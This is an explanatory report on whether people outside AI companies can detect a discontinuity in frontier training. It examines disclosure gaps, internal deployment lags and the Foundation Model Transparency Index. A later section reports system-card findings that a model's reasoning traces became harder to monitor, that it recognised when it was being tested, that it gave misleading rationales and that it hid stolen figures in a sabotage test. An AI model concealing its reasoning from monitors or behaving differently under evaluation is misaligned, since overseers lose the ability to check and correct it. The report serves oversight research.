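# Can outsiders detect a discontinuity in frontier AI training?

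## What is a discontinuity, and who would need to see it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models. They publish only part of what they know about training them, and their staff often work with a new model before customers get it. A discontinuity is a break with the earlier course of AI development: a jump in capability, a lasting change of pace, or a change in the kind of system that companies build. If one happened, the people who trained the model would see the evidence directly. Academics, independent researchers and most governments would have to infer it from products, papers and whatever the company chose to announce.

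### Training and the records it leaves

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes general-purpose models as being made in overlapping stages. Pretraining uses the most data. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

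At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next. Staff plot the loss against the computation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In past runs the loss has fallen along a smooth curve, so a team can fit the curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. A loss far below the forecast would be an early sign of a discontinuity, perhaps weeks before the run ended.

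Companies keep two other records alongside the loss curve. Compute logs list which chips ran which job and for how long. Checkpoints are saved copies of the weights, and staff can run internal tests on each one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the account of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that some companies have also begun to track how much computation they need to reach a fixed loss. If a new method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a loss that took the old method 3 × 10²⁵, the company has a compute multiplier of 3, and outsiders may never learn of it.

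After pretraining, the developer refines the model, and much of that work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to good outputs. The reward may come from human judgements, or from an automatic check when an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. This stage produces curves of average reward and transcripts of the attempts, and the developer also has the practice tasks themselves. One company employee at the workshop said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built alone.

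Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues write that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning text from its R1 model, at a reported cost of about $10,000, not counting pretraining. Distillation matters for secrecy because a company can sell the student while keeping the teacher private.

A finished model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses at run time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. They tend to do better on hard problems when the developer lets them write more. A company can therefore get better work out of the same weights by giving its own researchers much more run-time computation than it sells to customers. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinement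 after pretraining and from extra computation at run time. This makes the size of the pretraining run, which outsiders have long used as a rough guide to how good a model is, less reliable.

### Three test cases

In case A, a company finishes training a strong model in January and keeps it internal. The model is scored on a capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Its score is what the old trend predicted for the frontier in the middle of the following year. The company does not release the model but uses it for its own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Case A fits that definition, and nobody outside the company knows the model is exceptional. The setting, at least, is real. The Indian Express article *How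 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released by early November.

In case B, a company's best internal models gain as much on the index in one year as their predecessors gained in two, and the faster pace lasts. No single model stands out. Progress speeds up because AI systems do more of the research. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes this as a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and training techniques that go into the next AI, which then improves them further.

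Toner and colleagues discuss a model, based on Amdahl's law from computer science, of how much AI could speed up research. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 60% and *s* at 10, the factor is about 2.2. With *p* below one half, it cannot reach 2 however large *s* becomes, so a doubling from this source means that AI is speeding up at least half of the work. The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, and the workshop's participants did not agree that the list is fixed. On one alternative view, new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing. On another, faster research soon removes each bottleneck, and the speed-up compounds. A shortage of chips could also keep faster research from producing faster growth in capability.

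Case B closely resembles a real case. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

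Case C is a new design. The model reasons at length before it answers, but it passes along its intermediate results as lists of numbers instead of words. Its scores may lie exactly on trend. A developer could have ordinary engineering reasons for wanting this design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for severe risks, notes that current architectures give up much of their power to reason in long sequences so that pretraining can run in parallel, and that much stronger reasoning at run time may need a significant change of architecture. With the new design, people could no longer read the model's reasoning for signs of a bad plan. Even now they can do this only partly, because a written explanation may misrepresent the computation that produced the answer. The DeepMind paper treats checking for this as a task for future research.

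Cases A and B can look alike to outsiders for a while. Either could lead to the release of a model that beats expectations, and an observer would need to see later releases to know whether the trend had shifted once or become steeper. Case C might not produce any surprising scores.

### Who sees what

Visibility lag is the time between a change inside a company and the moment when outsiders could know of it. The lag ends when the evidence is available, even if nobody has yet drawn the conclusion. Its length depends on the observer. Stix and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it. The lag was six months for anyone who depended on the release, but shorter for an outside tester with early access.

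The general public and most academics see the least. They have only papers, the documents that companies publish with a release, and benchmark results. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that acknowledges this. He wrote that because most research happens inside the companies, external observers and policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating. Paying users see somewhat more, because they can run their own tests and watch prices and speed. But they can use only released models, with the safeguards and run-time limits that the company has chosen.

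Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can test some models before release if the company agrees. They mostly get to query the model and seldom see its training history.

Outside evaluators are harder to place, because what they can see depends on the agreement they work under. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. METR now has far more access. Anthropic has given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has waived its right to block what METR publishes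 under this arrangement but may still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including details of model architecture. In case C, METR's researchers might therefore learn of the new design in its first week but be free to say only that they had removed something about architecture.

Company staff see the most. Toner and colleagues write that researchers there have "front-row seats", but warn that subjective impressions sometimes mislead. Access also varies within a company, since someone on the pretraining team can watch the loss curve, while someone in sales may learn of a model shortly before customers do.

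Applied to the three cases, the ranking comes out roughly as follows.

| Observer | Case A: strong model kept inside | Case B: pace doubles | Case C: unreadable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and academics | A release, a leak or an announcement | Several releases above the old trend | A paper, if the company publishes one |
| Paying users | The release | The same releases, plus their own tests | Missing or odd traces, changes in speed and price |
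| Government institutes | The model, if the company submits it early | Scores of successive unreleased models | Raw traces, if the company supplies them |
| Evaluators with employee-level access | Internal test scores | Internal scores over time, interviews with staff | The design, with limits on what they may publish |
| Research staff | Checkpoint scores during the run | The same scores, and their own working days | The design, from the first experiments |

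Case B is hard in every row of the table. A change of pace shows only over time, so even staff need several measurements to tell a lasting change from one good quarter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated research, so they may also be the wrong tool for finding the cause.

### Why alignment researchers need the news

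Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to limit the damage when they do not. They experiment mostly on current language models, so their results apply to later systems only as far as those systems resemble today's. Most researchers assume this resemblance without saying so. Google DeepMind states the assumption in its plan, along with two others that matter here: that capability will not jump by large amounts while computation and research effort grow continuously, and that progress may nonetheless accelerate as AI automates research.

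The continuity assumption lets the plan postpone work on risks that no foreseeable system poses, because researchers should see the relevant capabilities coming. Researchers inside the company may well see them. But if a developer trains five models, each a little better than the last, and releases only the first and the fifth, everyone else sees a jump that insiders did not. Outsiders will have spent the months in which they might have prepared studying the first model. Ordinary progress and a long enough gap between releases can therefore produce Case A without any strange event in the training run.

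The plan's remedy for the acceleration in case B is to speed up safety research with the same AI tools. Its rationale is that safety and capabilities research share much of their daily work, such as implementing experiments and building datasets. This is reasonable for a laboratory that owns the tools. An academic group without access to the internal model gets no such help, and may not know that it now has half the time it planned for.

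A change of paradigm would be worse. If a different approach replaced the current one, many of the plan's proposals "will no longer be appropriate", and Google DeepMind would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach. Case C is probably not a change of paradigm, because the plan defines the current one broadly, as learning and search with growing computation and data and better algorithms. A model that reasons in numbers would still fit that definition. Much of the work on helping human judges assess outputs they could not assess alone would still be useful, but methods that depend on reading the trace would no longer have a readable trace to work with. How serious a discontinuity is therefore depends on whose method it breaks. A doctoral student three years into a project on monitoring traces would want to hear of case C long before the first product shipped, while there was still time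 to turn to interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

### Secrecy or competition

People who worry about a hidden discontinuity start from the companies' incentives. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do their work may earn the company more if used internally than if sold. If the first company to reach a decisive level of capability stands to take most of the market, it also has reason to keep rivals from getting the model or learning about it. Safe Superintelligence says that its only goal and only product is a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely release no models along the way. Toner and colleagues report that their participants broadly agreed that extreme acceleration is possible, though their views otherwise differed widely. They write that, under some assumptions,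 it could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

The opposite view also starts from incentives. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies recover the money by selling access. A company that withholds its best model loses customers to rivals, even if those rivals offer only their second best. Researchers also change employers and take their knowledge with them, and several companies tend to work on the same ideas at once. Some of the workshop's participants added that a system trained to do AI research would still need expensive data and trial and error in other fields before it could do much there. They said this would bring the system into contact with the world and give outsiders time to react. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that competition in 2025 was producing frequent releases,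 but claim that this "may quickly flip".

The argument from competition is strongest for case A, where the hidden thing is a product people would pay for. It is weaker for case B, because competition pushes companies to release models but not to reveal why the models arrive faster. It has little force for case C, because a company can sell a model's answers without explaining the design behind them.

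How large a gap "soon" leaves between internal and public models depends on how fast models improve. If the index rises by *g* points a year and the public gets models *L* years after the staff do, the best internal model is about *g* × *L* points above the best public one. At 12 points a year and a lag of six months, the gap is 6 points. If the pace doubled, as in case B, the gap would grow to 12 points even if competition held the lag at six months.

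## What do AI companies keep back about training?

Customers who get a model early still don't learn how the company made it. OpenAI used to explain much of this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on GPT-3, gave the number of layers (96), the number of weights (175 billion), the five text collections used in training, the share of each in the mixture, and the total computation, about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Readers could largely work out from the paper whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times the size.

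The turn towards secrecy came in March 2023, when OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method in its technical report. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and said it planned to share further details with third parties who could help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report includes a loss curve showing that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, but OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equalled 1, which hid the actual figure.

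### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led from Stanford, measures how far other companies have done the same. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people build other products on.) For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question worth one point, such as whether the company discloses the compute used in the final training run. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards.

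Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two team members then independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their initial scores or publish more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering them.

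The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Scores were lowest on the upstream questions, which are the most relevant here. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points.

| Company (model scored) | How it got its data | Size and content of data | Compute | Basic facts about the model |
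|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% |

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much less open companies have become since 2024. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point for stating that its model could do "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

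The set of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists scores of 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), 14 and 14 for the four newcomers. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall in the average score. This comparison is inexact because five of the 14 companies in the 2024 average dropped out. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

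Still, some of the decline is real. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years, including drops of 29 points for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025.

The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, which newer models have since replaced. The team announced the third edition on 9 December 2025 in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). That edition still seems to be the latest, since the Brazilian business magazine Exame presented it as current on 13 October 2026 in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Information about 2026 models has to come from the companies' own documents.

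### Data

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. The "Model Data and Training" section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has six sentences on training and no figures. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The rest of the section describes in general terms how reasoning models learn to think before answering, and would apply to any of OpenAI's recent reasoning models.

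OpenAI disclosed more about Astra in a summary of its training data, which European law requires. As late as March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although small open-source developers had published them. Four of the five summaries it reviewed met its standard.

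OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text (tokens are the word fragments a model reads). This is the top band on the form, so 11 trillion and 100 trillion would look the same. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and describes the sites it crawled only by type, such as legal resources and research repositories. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that transparency mandates leave hidden the practices, standards and rationales that shape AI systems. This is a serious gap for detecting a discontinuity, because a company could achieve a large gain by selecting its data better without changing any box on the form.

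The most useful lines in the summary concern synthetic data, meaning text and other material that AI models generate for training. The form has one line for naming the models on the market that generated this data and another for models that are not on the market. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on the first line. On the second, it says only that it used "specialized internal and third-party models". Case A might show up here, since a company with an exceptional in-house model would probably use it to make training data for the next release. But a reader cannot tell from OpenAI's wording whether these models include one that is a year and a half ahead of the trend or are only small tools, such as one that writes examples in rare languages.

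### Architecture, size and total compute

Six of the 13 companies in the index, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Wan and colleagues note that many of these companies publish model cards or technical reports, but that these usually omit such facts. OpenAI states in the Astra data summary that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. This rules out the hypothesis that Astra is an older model with more reinforcement learning, but doesn't reveal its design.

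Shortly before Astra's launch, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) explains the method in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through its layers once and then produces a word, so each step of a reasoning trace produces some text. In a looped transformer, a block of layers takes its own output as its next input several times before the model produces a word.

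This is the mechanism of case C, used in at least part of a real model. How close Astra comes to case C depends on quantities OpenAI has not published, mainly what share of the layers loops and how many times. If a block with a share *f* of the layers runs *k* times, the computation per token grows by a factor of about 1 + *f*(*k* − 1). A block with a tenth of the layers that runs twice adds 10%. A block with half the layers that runs eight times makes the computation 4.5 times as large and allows far more reasoning that does not appear in the text the model writes.

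Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by saying that the company cared deeply about keeping the reasoning readable, and several OpenAI researchers said it had limited the technique for that purpose. Pachocki promised more details later. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Nobody outside OpenAI could check its assurance, and the experts were debating the method only because someone had leaked the design.

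Knowing total compute would help most with case A. Suppose a new model scores far above the old trend. If the company used ten times as much compute as it did for the last model, the jump may have been predictable from the extra compute. If it used the same amount, the company has found a better method, and the next large run could bring a second jump. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, disclose the compute of the final training run. Google and xAI earned their single compute point for naming whose computers they used. Outsiders can estimate the totals, but the estimates are too rough to distinguish a modest gain in method from a somewhat larger run. A looped design makes them even rougher, because the number of weights no longer determines the computation per token.

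### Compute mix and practice tasks

A company's compute mix is how it divides its computation among pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments, data generation and running models. No other item on the list would be more informative about case B. For example, a company's total computation could stay level for a year while the share it spends on running its own models as researchers rises from 5% to 40%. Unlike the total, the mix would show that the company had changed how it does research, perhaps months before better models came out.

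IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion weights cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later refinement and the related experiments. The final pretraining run, which is what outsiders usually try to estimate, was a fifth of the cost. The company Writer spent $7–8 million on its model and reported about $6 million of that as compute and $1.5 million as research and development. These breakdowns differ so much that nobody could safely infer one company's from another's.

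Both models are tiny by frontier standards. Among the better-known developers in the index, DeepSeek got the point for disclosing how it allocates compute internally. OpenAI and Anthropic got none of the nine compute points. Companies rarely published their compute mix even in more open years, so little has been lost since 2020. But the missing information mattered less when pretraining took most of the compute.

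Companies now disclose less about reinforcement learning than they used to. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that it had hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and it gave the number of prompts for each stage of training. In the Astra data summary, OpenAI writes that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work", but it does not list the tasks or say how many there were. Seven of the 13 companies in the index name the capabilities they trained for after pretraining, which is some help but much less informative than a list of tasks.

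Knowing the training tasks would help an outsider interpret a surprising score. A model that jumps 20 points on a coding benchmark after practising on thousands of similar problems has probably improved less than one that makes the same jump without that practice. No company in the index discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. For case B, outsiders would also want to know who makes the tasks. If AI systems had taken over most of that work, as the employee with a thousand generated environments suggests they might, the supply of tasks could grow much faster than a human team could manage.

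Outsiders could answer some of these questions from training code, but of the 13, only IBM releases code that others can use to train and run its model. Developers release most models without training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate survey of the whole field.

### Reasoning traces

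When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw trace. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and read its full reasoning trace. For most leading American models, outsiders see at best a shortened or rewritten version of the trace.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that "GPT‑6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the previous model. Monitorability is how well an observer can work out from the available record what a model is doing and why. OpenAI added that Astra controlled its own trace better than Sol did and was less likely to write anything incriminating there.

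To measure this, OpenAI had Astra perform a task, then had a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI compared the monitor's verdict with the known facts. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor caught with the share of innocent ones it cleared, so a monitor can't score well by flagging every case. OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor. One saw only the reasoning trace, another saw only actions and final answers, and the third saw both.

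With the trace alone, monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. Most of the gap closed in longer traces, though in some tests Astra still gave an independent-looking rationale for an answer that the planted material had influenced. With actions and answers alone, monitors did better on Astra, so an outsider who ran the same tests without the traces would have concluded that Astra was easier to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI does not count all of that as good news, because in one sabotage task the monitors caught Astra more often because it hid stolen figures more clumsily than Sol did.

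Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's finding on how well its models control their reasoning traces. OpenAI told the models to write their traces in odd ways, such as alternating upper and lower case letters or thinking about something unrelated. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A user who sees only a summary cannot tell whether the model alternated its letters, or whether a bland summary reflects a bland trace. OpenAI also found that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models could. The company has no plans to offer customers that setting.

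Outside evaluators with special access got only part of what they needed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and to its traces for two of them. It found signs that Astra recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5. It could not compare Astra with Sol, the more obvious comparison, because it had never had access to Sol's traces. An evaluator needs raw traces from both the old and new models to detect a change.

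OpenAI cautions that its findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, though the system card also reports lower monitorability in tests without that instruction. OpenAI adds that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and it found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text. Outsiders cannot assess the cause of the decline. OpenAI writes in the card that control over the trace grew during reinforcement learning, that it is "fairly confident" it put no significant direct pressure on the traces when grading, and that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the difference. Testing the claim about grading would require the practice tasks and the rules for grading them. Testing the claim about architecture would require the architecture itself and a comparable model without the loops. Astra's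 users learned of the decline on launch day because OpenAI chose to measure it and publish an unflattering result.

### The companies' reasons

Companies usually defend their secrecy by citing competition or security, and critics add a third motive, fear of lawsuits over data. Blankvoort and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy about data to competition and a wish to avoid liability. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each reason explains withholding each item.

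| Item | Competition | Security | Litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Good for sources and filtering, poor for total size | Poor | Good as a motive |
| Architecture and size | Good | Fair, if the design makes dangerous systems cheaper | None |
| Total compute | Poor | Poor | None |
| Compute mix | Fair | Poor | None |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Good | Good for hacking and biology, otherwise poor | Fair, where tasks draw on other people's work |
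| Raw reasoning traces | Good | Fair, since traces can contain dangerous details | Little |

The cost of lawsuits could explain much of AI companies' silence about their training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. But fear of such a case gives a company no reason to hide how much computation it used. Secrecy to avoid lawsuits also works against the public interest more plainly than secrecy for the other reasons, because part of what the company is protecting is evidence that the plaintiffs might be entitled to.

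Security is a sound reason to withhold weights and detailed methods for dangerous tasks, but companies have used it to justify withholding more than that. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security when declining to answer some of the index's questions, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft, a topic where one might expect security concerns to be strongest.

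Competition is the reason for secrecy that applies to the most kinds of information. A rival that learned of a better architecture could copy it, and one that obtained raw reasoning traces could train its own model on them, as American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing. The looped design may help OpenAI prevent this, since Kahn notes that a model that writes out less of its reasoning is harder to distil. Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold total compute. A rival could use a figure such as 10²⁷ FLOP to work out roughly what the company had spent, but it can already estimate that from chip purchases and data centres, and the figure wouldn't help it get the same result for less.

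IBM's score shows that a company can answer every upstream question and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a matter of organisational choice, but this probably understates what frontier companies would lose by disclosing. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness in a supplier, and few rivals would gain much from the recipe for a $10 million model. OpenAI's rivals would gain more from seeing Astra's architecture than IBM's did from seeing Granite's. They would gain much less if OpenAI published, to the nearest ten per cent, the share of its computation used by AI systems doing OpenAI's research. For case B, that figure would be more useful to outsiders than the architecture.

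## How long do new methods and models stay inside the companies?

Some of what companies withhold comes out later, but in pieces. People may hear of a model months before they can use it, and may then use it for years without learning how it works. The announcement lag is the time between a company having a working model and announcing it. The access lag runs from the announcement to the first use by outsiders. The method lag runs from the announcement until outsiders can read how to build such a model, whether from the company, a leak or a rival.

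In case A, where a company keeps a strong model inside, the announcement usually ends the visibility lag. In case C, where the design has unreadable reasoning, outsiders also have to wait out the method lag. In case B, where the pace doubles, outsiders need dates for several models, and a change in the announcement lag can mislead them. Suppose a company finishes two models twelve months apart, then releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The public sees them six months apart, so the pace seems to have doubled even though it hasn't changed. If the delays were reversed, two models finished six months apart would reach the public twelve months apart, and outsiders would miss a real doubling.

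### Six models

Companies disclose different starting points, so the times below start at the end of training for GPT-4, at the first wide internal use for Claude Mythos Preview, and at the start of a training run for OpenAI's latest mathematics model. "Not disclosed" means the company left the method out of what it published with the announcement.

| Model | Working inside the company | Announcement lag | Access lag | Method lag |
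|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 8 August 2022 | 218 days, to 14 March 2023 | None | Not disclosed |
| o1-preview | Unknown | 295 days from the first press reports to 12 September 2024 | None | 130 days, through a rival |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Unknown | Unknown; announced 19 July 2025 | At least 40 days | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 42 days, to 7 April 2026 | None for selected partners; 63 days until a public release of a later model | Not disclosed |
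| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown; announced by 1 August 2026 | About 33 days | Partial leak before release |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | 28 August 2026 | 11 days, to 8 September 2026 | At least 28 days | Not disclosed |

The 218-day figure for GPT-4 comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those 218 days, using the weaker GPT-3.5. Very few outsiders knew that the product that introduced most people to language models was already well behind what OpenAI had internally.

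Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview much sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company therefore held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time before letting staff use the model widely from 24 February. For the next six weeks, Anthropic's latest risk report described no model more capable than the older Claude Opus 4.6. On 7 April the company gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to a number of organisations that maintain important software. Everyone else waited until June for Claude Fable 5, the release that Cloutier and colleagues count as the end of the delay. In April outsiders could at least start debating the size of the jump, but they learned little about its cause. Anthropic described the training as a "proprietary mix" of data followed by "substantial post-training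 and fine-tuning", which would fit most recent models.

OpenAI's newest mathematics model had the shortest announcement lag. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI revealed that it had been training a model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" since 28 August. It had released Astra only five days before this announcement, so the stronger model was already in training when Astra came out.

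The real lag was probably longer than eleven days. OpenAI describes a step change in the model's performance by 1 September, four days into the run, which suggests that the run started from an existing strong model. The public might also have waited longer if OpenAI had not been worried about being beaten. The company set the model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions with a $1 million prize for each, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them.

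About 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours to produce what OpenAI claims is a case in which the standard equations of fluid flow break down. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported on 19 October that mathematicians still could not agree on whether the proof solves the problem. They can at least examine the proof, but no outsider can test the comparison with Astra. The Next Web complained that outsiders can't test OpenAI's assurances about how it did the work either. An announcement is much weaker evidence than a measurement because it shows only that a company believes it has something exceptional.

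Outsiders now hear about OpenAI's unreleased models mainly through mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published on 20 February, reported an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had found a disproof of an 80-year-old geometry conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model. Ten more results followed in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that they came from an internal version of Astra. In early October, while the Navier–Stokes model was still unreleased, OpenAI published manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

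OpenAI can make these announcements because publishing a proof doesn't give away the model that found it. If the same model discovered a way to train its successor with a third of the computation, the result might be just as impressive, but OpenAI would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Outsiders therefore learn more about internal models' abilities in mathematics, where progress does little to speed up AI research, than about their ability to improve AI training, which would speed it up most.

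### How the reasoning method became public

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a new method moving from one company to everyone else. The first hints came from OpenAI. In May 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.) described training a second model to grade each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, then using it to pick the best of many attempts. That July, OpenAI hired Noam Brown, known for poker and Diplomacy programs that plan ahead before they act. Cloutier and colleagues see both as signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning. An attentive outsider could have inferred the research direction that summer, but not whether the research was succeeding.

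On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters and The Information reported on a project called Q*. Reuters' sources said that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, and that the new model could solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter. Some outsiders thought the name combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and A*, a search algorithm, and guessed that the model explored a tree of possible next steps.

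In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and involved a special way of refining a model after pretraining. The report compared this to a method published at Stanford in 2022, which trains a model on its own written explanations that led to correct answers. By then, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing research on using extra computation at run time. Two months before the release, a careful reader could have worked out roughly what was coming from these clues, but could also have reached several wrong conclusions.

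OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, published the same day, explained that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing before answering. The model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12% and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, averaged 74%. Outsiders could now see a jump in capability and name its general cause. But the charts plotting scores against training and thinking time gave no figures for computation, and OpenAI did not describe the practice tasks, how it rewarded the model, or whether it used a step-by-step grader or a search tree.

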